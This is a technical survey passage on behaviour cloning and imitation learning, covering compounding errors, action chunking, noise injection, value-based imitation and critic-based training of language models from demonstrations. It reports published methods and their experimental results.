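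When a small error pushes $x$ away from zero, a smooth learner that has copied the demonstrations responds with roughly $u=ax-0.75y$ for some number $a$. Each step then multiplies $x$ by $1.5+a$ in system 1 and by $a-0.875$ in system 2. For the error to shrink, $a$ must lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in system 1, but between −0.125 and 1.875 in system 2. No value of $a$ meets both conditions, and the best compromise, $a=-0.3125$, lets the error grow by 19% per step in either system.

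System 1 is stable without any control because the coordinate $y$ pushes back against $x$. The expert's response to $y$ cancels that push, so a learner that copies the response removes the source of stability. The expert itself remains stable because it also corrects $x$ directly. In the full construction, the first error comes from a separate region where the expert's action follows a curve that is hard to learn exactly.

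Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a system of this kind. During training, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its performance in the system got worse, and random actions did better than any learned policy. Held-out prediction error is therefore a poor way to decide when to stop training.

A learner that knows the dynamics can avoid this result by restricting itself to policies that stabilise them. Ordinary cloning also avoids it if the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction, because the gap then grows only polynomially. But if the dynamics are unstable without control, demonstrations alone can leave a gap that grows as $2^H\varepsilon_n$ until it reaches a constant, for every kind of policy, including randomised policies and policies with memory. The proof requires a state with enough dimensions, at least 43 for a horizon of 100.

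### Acting in chunks

Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions and carry out several of them before looking at the state again. Practitioners adopted this method, called action chunking, partly to hide the delay of large networks and partly to encourage longer plans. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) found another reason for it in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The learner can't react to its own errors while a chunk is running, and in a stable system those errors fade.

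In the example, suppose the learner has the policy for system 2 but is in system 1. If it reacts at every step, $x$ grows by a factor of 2.375 each time. If it instead plans in chunks, it makes one correction, which would bring the state to zero in system 2, and applies no further control for the rest of the chunk. The wrong correction still increases $x$ at first, but with chunks of 16 steps, the system's own stability reduces $x$ to 36% of its previous size by the end of each chunk. With chunks of fewer than 12 steps, the error keeps growing.

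Zhang and colleagues prove that once chunks are long enough, the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectories is at most the squared prediction error on the demonstrations times a constant that doesn't depend on the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system and the policy. The theorem assumes that the learner's policy would stabilise the dynamics it implicitly predicts, but those predictions needn't be accurate.

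They tested this on a simulated robot that hangs up a tool, using 100 demonstrations and giving the learner the full state. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate, but predicting long sequences and executing only the first action did not. Chunking did very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that isn't stable without feedback. Robot arms often avoid this problem because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them, which makes the combined system stable.

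### Disturbing the expert

For unstable systems, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the robot executes them, but record the action the expert intended. In the example with two systems, noise in $u$ moves $x$ away from zero, and the expert's next action shows whether the right response is $-1.5x$ or $+0.875x$. The learner's mistakes also enter through the controls, so the noise pushes the state in the same directions as those mistakes. Pomerleau had shifted camera images sideways for a similar purpose, but he had to calculate the correct steering himself.

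Half of the demonstrations remain undisturbed, because noise moves the average trajectory slightly and a learner trained only on noisy runs would copy that shift. If the expert and dynamics are smooth and the expert keeps the system stable, the squared distance from the expert's trajectory is then at most of order

$$\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\times\text{(squared prediction error on the mixed data)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Larger noise helps as long as the system still behaves smoothly, since the learner sees bigger corrections.

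On HalfCheetah, adding noise to the expert's actions while recording the intended ones matched DAgger, even though the expert gave all its demonstrations before training began and never saw the learner's mistakes. Recording the noisy actions instead ruined the results. The experts were trained programs, which noise doesn't disrupt, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise may be unsuitable for tasks that need great dexterity.

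### Rounding actions

Another response is to make the actions discrete. Several large robot models divide each control into bins and predict the bin, as a language model predicts the next word. Log loss then works again, but the binning introduces a rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, published in March 2026, analyses how this error combines with the error from limited data. The error from limited data shrinks at the best possible rate. More demonstrations don't reduce the rounding error, but it grows only polynomially with the horizon.

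This doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound, because the analysis makes a stronger assumption about the expert. It requires stable dynamics and an expert that chooses almost the same bins with almost the same probabilities in nearby states. A deterministic expert whose action changes gradually with the state doesn't meet this requirement in general, and imitating one can still produce exponential errors.

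The type of rounding also affects performance. Equal bins limit the error everywhere. For example, rounding a steering angle to the nearest degree never changes it by more than half a degree. Some systems instead learn a set of representative actions from the data. This learned rounding can be accurate on average in the expert's states but still map similar actions to very different representatives, which can lead to a large performance gap. The same work proposes a remedy that uses a model of the dynamics and removes the smoothness requirement. It also proves lower bounds that generally match its upper bound.

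### One arm, four policies

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, October 2026) compared four chunking policies on a real SO-101 robot arm, which costs a few hundred dollars in parts. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch. ACT uses a transformer network to predict 100 actions at a time, and Diffusion Policy repeatedly refines random noise into an action sequence. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, which take a written instruction as well as images and had already been trained on data from other robots. The table shows each policy's success rate over 20 to 50 attempts per entry.

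| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

Pretraining helped a lot when demonstrations were scarce. With 12 demonstrations, the pretrained π0.5 got its gripper around the ball in 27 of 40 attempts, compared with 6 of 60 for ACT. With 100, ACT got its gripper around the ball in 59 of 60 attempts and delivered nearly every ball it carried, while π0.5 still lost the ball during many grasps. ACT's lead at 100 and 200 demonstrations is too small to be conclusive.

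Many failures occurred because the demonstrations began with idle time, a median of 2.8 seconds before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy predicts 1.6 seconds ahead, so it learned to stay still in the opening frames, and the arm never started in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle frames, that fell to 15 of 150, and the table uses this version. SmolVLA trained on the uncut recordings and never started in 94 of 200 attempts. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, far enough to include the first movement, and always started. π0.5 also always started, although its predictions are as short as SmolVLA's, so prediction length can't be the whole explanation.

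The method used to adapt π0.5 to the task mattered even more than the number of demonstrations. Training only 0.07% of its weights, a common way to save memory, led to 4 successes in 110 attempts. Training the whole part of the network that produces actions, about 17% of the weights, led to 130 successes in 200 attempts.

More demonstrations may still help despite the flat results at the right of the table, because each policy trained for a fixed number of steps. π0.5 saw each frame about 31 times with 12 demonstrations but only twice with 200. The study also covers a single task, the person scoring the attempts knew which policy was running, and two tests of the same trained policy differed by an average of 2 successes in 10. All four policies output target positions to an arm with its own low-level control. In theory, chunking should be safe in that setting, but the study didn't test this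 because it didn't vary the chunk length.

### When the learner can't represent the expert

A learner may see everything the expert sees and still be unable to copy it, as is common when a small network has to imitate a large one. Viano and colleagues connect this kind of misspecification with slow learning and with performance that stops improving despite ample data. Two 2025 papers, by Rohatgi and colleagues and by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, dealt with the problem.

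In July 2026, Viano and colleagues proposed representing how good the expert's actions are instead of the actions themselves. Suppose a driver has two equally good routes and chooses between them according to the song on the radio. A policy that copies the driver has to recognise songs, but the driver's value function only has to record that the routes are equally good. Viano and colleagues construct tasks in which any policy class that contains the expert's policy must be exponentially large, but a two-dimensional class of value functions is enough.

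The difficulty is that the learner sees neither rewards nor values. OVI (on-policy value-based imitation) gets around it with the handover argument that bounds DAgger's gap, by which the gap depends on how far the expert's actions beat the learner's under $Q^{\pi_E}$ in the states that the learner reaches. The learner doesn't know $Q^{\pi_E}$, but if it belongs to a class $\mathcal Q$, a policy that does well against every member of $\mathcal Q$ also does well against the true one. OVI trains a separate policy for each step, from the first to the last:

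1. Run the policies already trained for the earlier steps, record the states they reach at step $h$, and ask the expert for an action in each.
2. Start with a policy that chooses uniformly at random.
3. Find the $Q$ in the class under which the expert's answers beat the current policy by the most.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale.
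5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then use the average of the resulting policies at step $h$.

Working forwards keeps the problem stable, because the states at step $h$ depend only on policies that are already final. The number of expert queries needed for a gap of $\varepsilon$ is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{H^5\,Q_{\max}^4\,\log A\,\log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward and $A$ the number of actions. The size of the policy class doesn't appear. As a practical estimate the bound is useless: for 100 steps, four actions, $Q_{\max}=1$, $\log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)=20$ and a gap of 0.1, it comes to about $3\times10^{15}$ queries, ignoring constants. A variant called OVI+ reduces this to about two billion by reusing the expert's answers, but its bound on practice runs remains far larger.

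### Why recordings of the expert are not enough

A learner that can represent only the value function needs the queries. Suppose a driver first takes the north or the south road and then turns left or right. After the north road, either turn leads to the destination. After the south road, only one does, and the learner doesn't know which. The expert knows, so both roads are equally good for the expert. The value functions for the two possibilities differ only at the southern junction.

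The expert always goes north, so the recordings never include the junction on the southern road. A policy that depends only on the values has to treat the two roads alike, so it goes south half the time. In at least one of the two cases, it then takes the wrong turn at the junction at least half the time, and so misses the destination on at least a quarter of trips, even with unlimited recordings. Viano and colleagues prove this for a broad class of methods that derive policies from value functions.

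A cloned policy would copy "north". But suppose there are many starting towns, and the road to the familiar junction runs north from some and south from others. Cloning then needs demonstrations from almost every town. Viano and colleagues prove that, even with two steps and only two candidate value functions, any method that uses only recordings can need on the order of $X/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, where $X$ is the number of states. Asking the expert a single question at the unfamiliar junction would be enough. Foster and colleagues' comparison couldn't show this benefit of interaction, because they assumed that the learner could represent the expert's policy.

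Even a learner that knows the reward function exactly and can query the expert needs on the order of $X/\varepsilon$ rounds on some two-step tasks, because it can't tell from the reward which actions lead to the rewarding states.

### OVI and SPOIL

SPOIL, a 2025 method by Moulin and colleagues, also learns value functions and alternates between choosing a $Q$ and improving the policy, but it uses only recordings. A second form of the handover argument averages over the expert's states, so it needs no practice runs, but it contains the learner's value function $Q^\pi$ instead of the expert's. SPOIL's guarantee therefore requires $\mathcal Q$ to contain the value function of every policy the learner produces, which amounts to an assumption about the dynamics. Viano and colleagues show that $\mathcal Q$ needs to contain only the expert's value function if the expert is optimal and its recordings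 cover the state space well enough, though they don't consider such coverage easy to get.

The comparison used four small simulated control tasks. The expert was a network with two layers of 64 units, and the learners had layers of 2 to 64 units. Cloning and SPOIL received 10 demonstrations, while DAgger and OVI received 10 rounds of expert answers on their own trajectories. Cloning and DAgger both did well at full width but got worse as the networks shrank. OVI was the best method at every size and still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI, especially on a pole-balancing task and on swinging up a two-link arm.

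In another test, on an artificial task with a huge number of equally good policies, OVI closed the performance gap much faster than DAgger, although its trajectories never resembled the expert's. The four control tasks are more relevant to practice, but they are simple, and network width is only a rough measure of what a learner can represent. The experiments also used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps, which the query bound doesn't cover.

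## Language models trained on demonstrations, from 2024

Language models are probably the most widely used product of behaviour cloning. A model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a huge collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on the same task using reference answers to prompts. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) treat this as a decision problem. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and each transition appends that token, so a 500-token answer is a demonstration with a horizon of 500. Fine-tuning minimises the sum of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the reference tokens, which is the log loss in Foster and colleagues' analysis of cloning.

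This setting removes some of the usual obstacles to IRL. The learner knows the dynamics exactly and can start from any text. The dynamics are also deterministic, so min-max IRL and maximum likelihood agree on any data. Potential shaping creates less ambiguity about the reward because, for a soft-optimal expert without discounting, the shaping terms cancel over a complete answer. The answer's total reward must therefore be its log-probability under the expert plus a constant for the prompt, and only the division of that total among the tokens remains unknown.

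Other obstacles remain. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{45}$ texts of ten tokens, so almost every state is new. Practice is slow because the model writes its answers one token at a time. It also can't delete a wrong token, which limits what it can learn from practising recovery. Reference answers often leave out the reasoning behind them. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out in *Escaping the Verifier* that cloning an expert who thinks before answering would mean adding up the answer's probability over every possible line of thought, which is impractical.

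### First attempts in 2024

Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted IQ-Learn to language. For each reference token, their method minimises

$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\Big(V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\Big)^2.$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, and it is the only term left when $\lambda=0$. The bracket contains the reward that IQ-Learn infers for the token, so the second term penalises large rewards. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. Adding the same number to all the scores doesn't change the probabilities, so the scores' overall level has no effect on ordinary fine-tuning. The new method uses that level to represent $V$. With $\gamma=1$, the penalty vanishes if $V$ falls by $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ at each token, and $V$ then measures how unpredictable the rest of the answer is. Later tokens therefore affect the training of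 earlier ones.

The method needs no practice, and an update took 4% longer than fine-tuning on the smallest model and 31% longer on the largest. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested it on models with up to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. It modestly improved performance on school mathematics, summarisation and translation, and more clearly increased the variety of the answers. Task performance improved more with longer answers and smaller datasets, as expected if the method reduces compounding errors. Adding the model's own answers to the training data increased variety but hardly improved accuracy. GAIL was hard to stabilise and worked only on models that had already been fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

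The inferred rewards tracked resemblance to the references better than correctness. Their rank correlation with word overlap was 0.64 on summaries, while their correlation with a correct result was 0.17 on mathematics. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the mathematics correlation is low because correctness depends only on the final number, while the reward adds up over the whole solution.

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced the same year, does use the model's own answers. It starts from a fine-tuned model $p_0$, and each round $t$ has two steps:

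1. Let the current model $p_t$ write an answer $y'$ to each prompt $x$ in the fine-tuning data, which already contains a reference answer $y$.
2. Train the next model $p_\theta$ to minimise $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where
$$z=\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}.$$

The loss falls as the new model raises the probability of the reference answer relative to the old model's. The same network acts as discriminator and policy, so there is no separate reward to train. With perfect training, the new model's probabilities are proportional to $p_t\,(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)^{1/\lambda}$. Suppose the references give answer A to a prompt 90% of the time and the model gives it 50% of the time. With $\lambda=2$, three rounds raise the model's rate to 75%, then 84%, then 87%. It can't rise above the references' 90%, a limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

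SPIN raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, using 50,000 prompts from its original fine-tuning data. Two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning added less than one point. SPIN also did about as well as training on 62,000 additional pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked. Since SPIN and fine-tuning have the same ideal solution, the gain must come from how training approaches that solution with finite data. OpenAI models wrote the dialogues containing the reference answers, which Chen and colleagues describe as human, so the experiment is closer to imitating a stronger model.

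### How a critic learns style

By 2025, the usual way to teach models to reason was reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that checks whether the final answer is correct. Many tasks, such as writing a poem, have no verifier. Three later methods instead train a critic on demonstrations and use its output as the reward, as GAIL did for robots.

The critic may reward the expert's style instead of the expert's competence, because style is easier to recognise. As in GAIL, the best critic gives an answer the score $p_E/(p_E+\pi)$, where $p_E$ and $\pi$ are its probabilities under the expert and the model. Suppose the solution to a problem is 24, and the expert always writes "The answer is 24". The model writes just "24" half the time and "25" the other half. The expert never writes either, so the best critic gives both a score of zero and the reward doesn't favour the right one. Correctness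 affects the reward only once the model adopts the expert's wording. If the model is then still wrong half the time, the correct answer scores $1/(1+0.5)\approx0.67$ and the wrong one scores zero.

### Checking agreement with the expert

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 31% of the problems when the critic was trained simply to separate expert solutions from the model's. Labelling the critic's training data differently raised this to 56%.

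Their method, R-AIRL, uses demonstrations that include the expert's full reasoning. After 250 steps of training the critic alone, each round does the following:

1. Sample eight worked solutions to each problem from the model.
2. Label the expert's solutions positive, along with any of the model's that reach the expert's final answer. Label the model's other solutions negative, along with corrupted copies of the expert's.
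3. Train the critic to estimate the probability $D$, at chosen tokens, that a solution is positive.
4. Reward the model with $\log D-\log(1-D)$, averaged over the solution, and update it with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

The model's style now appears among the positives and the expert's among the negatives, so style alone no longer separates the two groups. For GSM8K, the corruptions change a number, flip an arithmetic sign or swap the final answer with an earlier figure. For medical and general science questions, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. As Fanconi and colleagues added these measures, the reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54, and its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

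The experiments covered three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, each trained separately on three datasets. A critic that scored only the end of a solution beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases but fell 1.2 to 5.2 points short of a verifier. Scoring every token gave more detailed feedback but could make training collapse. One model solved 86% of GSM8K problems with the end-of-solution critic but only 38% with the token-by-token critic.

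The token-by-token critic was more useful for finding mistakes. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into a correct solution, the steepest fall in one critic's reward came within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with 12% by chance. Using critics to select among 16 solutions to the same problem also beat random selection in 26 of 27 settings.

On these datasets, checking whether a final answer matches the expert's is equivalent to using a verifier, provided the expert is right, although Fanconi and colleagues say that R-AIRL needs no external verifier. The results therefore show that a learned reward can preserve most of the verifier's signal and locate errors within a solution, but not that the method would work on essays or poems, where two good answers can differ.

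### Comparing two answers

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, needs only questions and expert answers. A single language model plays both policy and critic:

1. As policy, the model reasons about a question and writes several answers.
2. As critic, it sees one of these answers beside the expert's, reasons about them, and either picks the one it believes is the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, and the critic earns 1 if it picks the expert's. Both earn a smaller reward for a tie.
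4. One GRPO update trains both roles.

The option to declare a tie matters when the two answers are equally good, because a critic that had to choose would be guessing, which would add noise to the policy's reward. With a tie reward of 0.55, one of the settings that Cai and colleagues used, the critic does better by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. Seeing the expert's answer also makes the critic's task easier. In mathematics, for instance, it can check whether the two results agree without solving the problem.

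To counter superficial tricks, the critic reasons before giving its verdict, and half its comparisons use answers from earlier rounds. Without those old answers, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks that the critic no longer detected. On DeepMath, a collection of harder mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.3% with the full method and 35.4% without the old answers. It scored 35.9% when the critic didn't reason and 36.9% when the critic judged one answer at a time.

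Cai and colleagues compared RARO with four baselines: fine-tuning on the expert's answers, fine-tuning on those answers with reasoning added by the model, repeated preference training in favour of the expert, and a reward based on how probable the expert's answer was given the model's reasoning. RARO beat all four on every task. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO scored 57.5% on DeepMath, compared with 49.3% for the best baseline and 66.2% with a verifier. Fine-tuning on the answers lowered the score from 44.2% to 42.3%.

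Poetry is the task closest to RARO's purpose. GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poem to the expert's 25% of the time, compared with 6% after fine-tuning. Training was less stable on poetry, and the rewards of both roles oscillated. The result is weaker evidence than the mathematics scores because it depends on another language model's judgments. On tasks where a verifier exists, RARO takes more training steps to reach the same accuracy as training with the verifier.

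### A larger judge

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., October 2026) used a simpler critic and closed the remaining gap with verifier-based training on three tasks. Its method, RAL (reinforced adversarial learning), trains a judge separate from the policy. The judge sees the prompt and one final answer, but not the reasoning, and outputs a single token to classify the answer as reference or generated. The policy's reward is the probability the judge assigns to "reference", or zero if the answer is badly formatted. GRPO updates the policy, and supervised learning updates the judge. Training skips most judge updates when the judge becomes too accurate, because the policy can't learn from a judge that rejects everything.

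Bou and colleagues expect competition between the policy and the judge to counter style in RAL, which has no special labels or corruptions for this purpose. Once the policy has copied a superficial feature, that feature should no longer help the judge, which would then have to use deeper ones. This depends on the judge's ability. In Countdown-Code, where the model writes an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, success rose from 72% with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to 88% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The answers in the three tasks are also short numbers, expressions or formulas, so their style can vary little.

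The best-critic formula helps explain why RAL can match a verifier. If a problem has only one correct answer, written one way, and the policy produces it with probability $p$, the best critic scores that answer $1/(1+p)$ and every other answer zero. The correct answer always scores at least 0.5, so the reward works like a verifier's. If there are several correct answers, as in Countdown-Code, the critic may also give low scores to correct answers that are rare among the references.

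The table gives success rates in percent. Fanconi and colleagues' scores are for the end-of-solution critic. The tasks and models differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Task | Fine-tuning | Learned reward | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| R-AIRL | General science, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| R-AIRL | Medicine, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
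| RARO | Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| RARO | DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| RARO | DeepMath, 7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| RAL | Four-digit multiplication, 4B judge | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| RAL | Countdown-Code, 32B judge | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| RAL | Chemical formulas, 32B judge | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

Cloning answers alone has limits in multiplication because the fine-tuned model has to write the product of two four-digit numbers without any working, whereas RAL rewards any reasoning that leads to the product. But on the chemistry task, where the model converts a written description of a molecule into its formula, plain fine-tuning beat every form of reinforcement learning tested.

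RAL's lead over the verifier should be treated with some caution because Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer. In Countdown-Code, the 32-billion-parameter judge overtook the verifier only by step 4,000, and the lead is within the margin of error there and in multiplication. RAL learned faster on the chemistry task. Bou and colleagues attribute this to the verifier giving no signal when all the answers in a group are wrong, since GRPO rewards only differences within the group. A judge can still score one wrong answer above another, and its scores tended to be higher for answers closer to the correct one.

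For open-ended writing, it was essential to keep training the judge. Bou and colleagues used biomedical abstracts as references but didn't specify the field in the policy's input. With RAL, the policy learned to write about biomedicine and kept a wide range of topics. When a fixed language model supplied the reward instead, 125 of 128 abstracts ended up being about microplastics in Pacific oysters, even though that model had been given the field and a real abstract for comparison.

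In the last experiment, a 32-billion-parameter policy wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grants from their titles, with a 235-billion-parameter judge. Biomedical researchers saw each abstract beside the real one and mistook RAL's for the real one 55% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The rate was 44% before training and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the commercial models tested. The margin of error was 9 points, so the improvement from training isn't certain. Language models were fooled less often, but RAL raised that rate from at most 4% to 35%. Because the policy had only a title, it made up its preliminary findings. The test measures resemblance to real abstracts, which is weak evidence of scientific merit.

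### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

When the expert is a language model, the learner does not need a critic. In distillation, a smaller student imitates a larger teacher, which assigns a probability to every possible token. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher's probabilities serve as feedback, much as DAgger queries the expert about states the learner reached.

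The usual aim is a low reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\big(\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_E(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Minimising the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher is reinforcement learning with the reward $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ and an entropy bonus. The student doesn't have to infer this reward, because it is the log-probability the teacher assigns to each action.

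The direction of the KL divergence matters when the student can't represent everything the teacher does. Suppose a teacher gives two good answers 49.5% of the time each and a nonsensical one 1% of the time. One student gives all three equally often. Another gives the first answer 98% of the time and the others 1% each. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers minimises forward KL, which is 0.36 for the even student and 1.59 for the narrow one, so it selects the student that writes nonsense a third of the time. Reverse KL is 0.91 for the even student and 0.63 for the narrow one, so minimising it selects the narrow student.

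Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, worked out in October 2026 how much data this requires. Their student picks from a class $\Pi$ that needn't contain the teacher, a case that cloning's best bounds exclude. After $T$ responses, the guarantees have the form

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)\;\le\;C_1\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)+C_2\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T},$$

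where both divergences cover whole responses. If no student in the class makes any response more than $e^B$ times as likely as the teacher does, and the teacher reveals its probabilities for every possible next token, the best achievable $C_1$ and $C_2$ are both of order $B$. This is true whether the student or the teacher writes the responses.

Some practical systems use only the teacher's probability for the token that appears in the text. This does not change the order of the guarantee when the teacher generates the text, but it can greatly increase the number of responses needed when the student does. Suppose the teacher strongly prefers one token out of thousands. The student may generate many tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability before it finds the preferred one, while a single response from the teacher would probably show it. With $B=10$, a large vocabulary and a large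 policy class, the student can need on the order of 2,000 times as many responses in the worst case.

Liu and colleagues also prove that common training objectives can fail even when the teacher reveals everything. These objectives fit the next student to the teacher on text that earlier students wrote. Suppose a bad student often writes a phrase after which a good student would do badly, although the good student would hardly ever write that phrase itself. Judged on the bad student's text, the good one looks worse, and training can keep the bad one indefinitely. Their algorithm avoids this as follows:

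1. Draw a student at random, according to weights that start equal, and let it write a response.
2. For every student in the class, add up its divergence from the teacher along the response, counting at most 1 in total.
3. Reduce the contribution of any position that a student would reach less often than the writer did.
4. Lower the weights of students that compare badly with the writer, and raise the weights of those that compare well.

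After the last round, the algorithm selects the student with the greatest weight. This achieves the optimal guarantee but needs a separate weight for every policy in the class, which is impossible for neural networks. Liu and colleagues leave a practical version and any experiments to later work. The guarantee also doesn't remove the problem of long responses, because $B$ can grow with length. If each token can be at most 10% more likely under the student than under the teacher, the only general limit on $B$ for 1,000 tokens is about 95.
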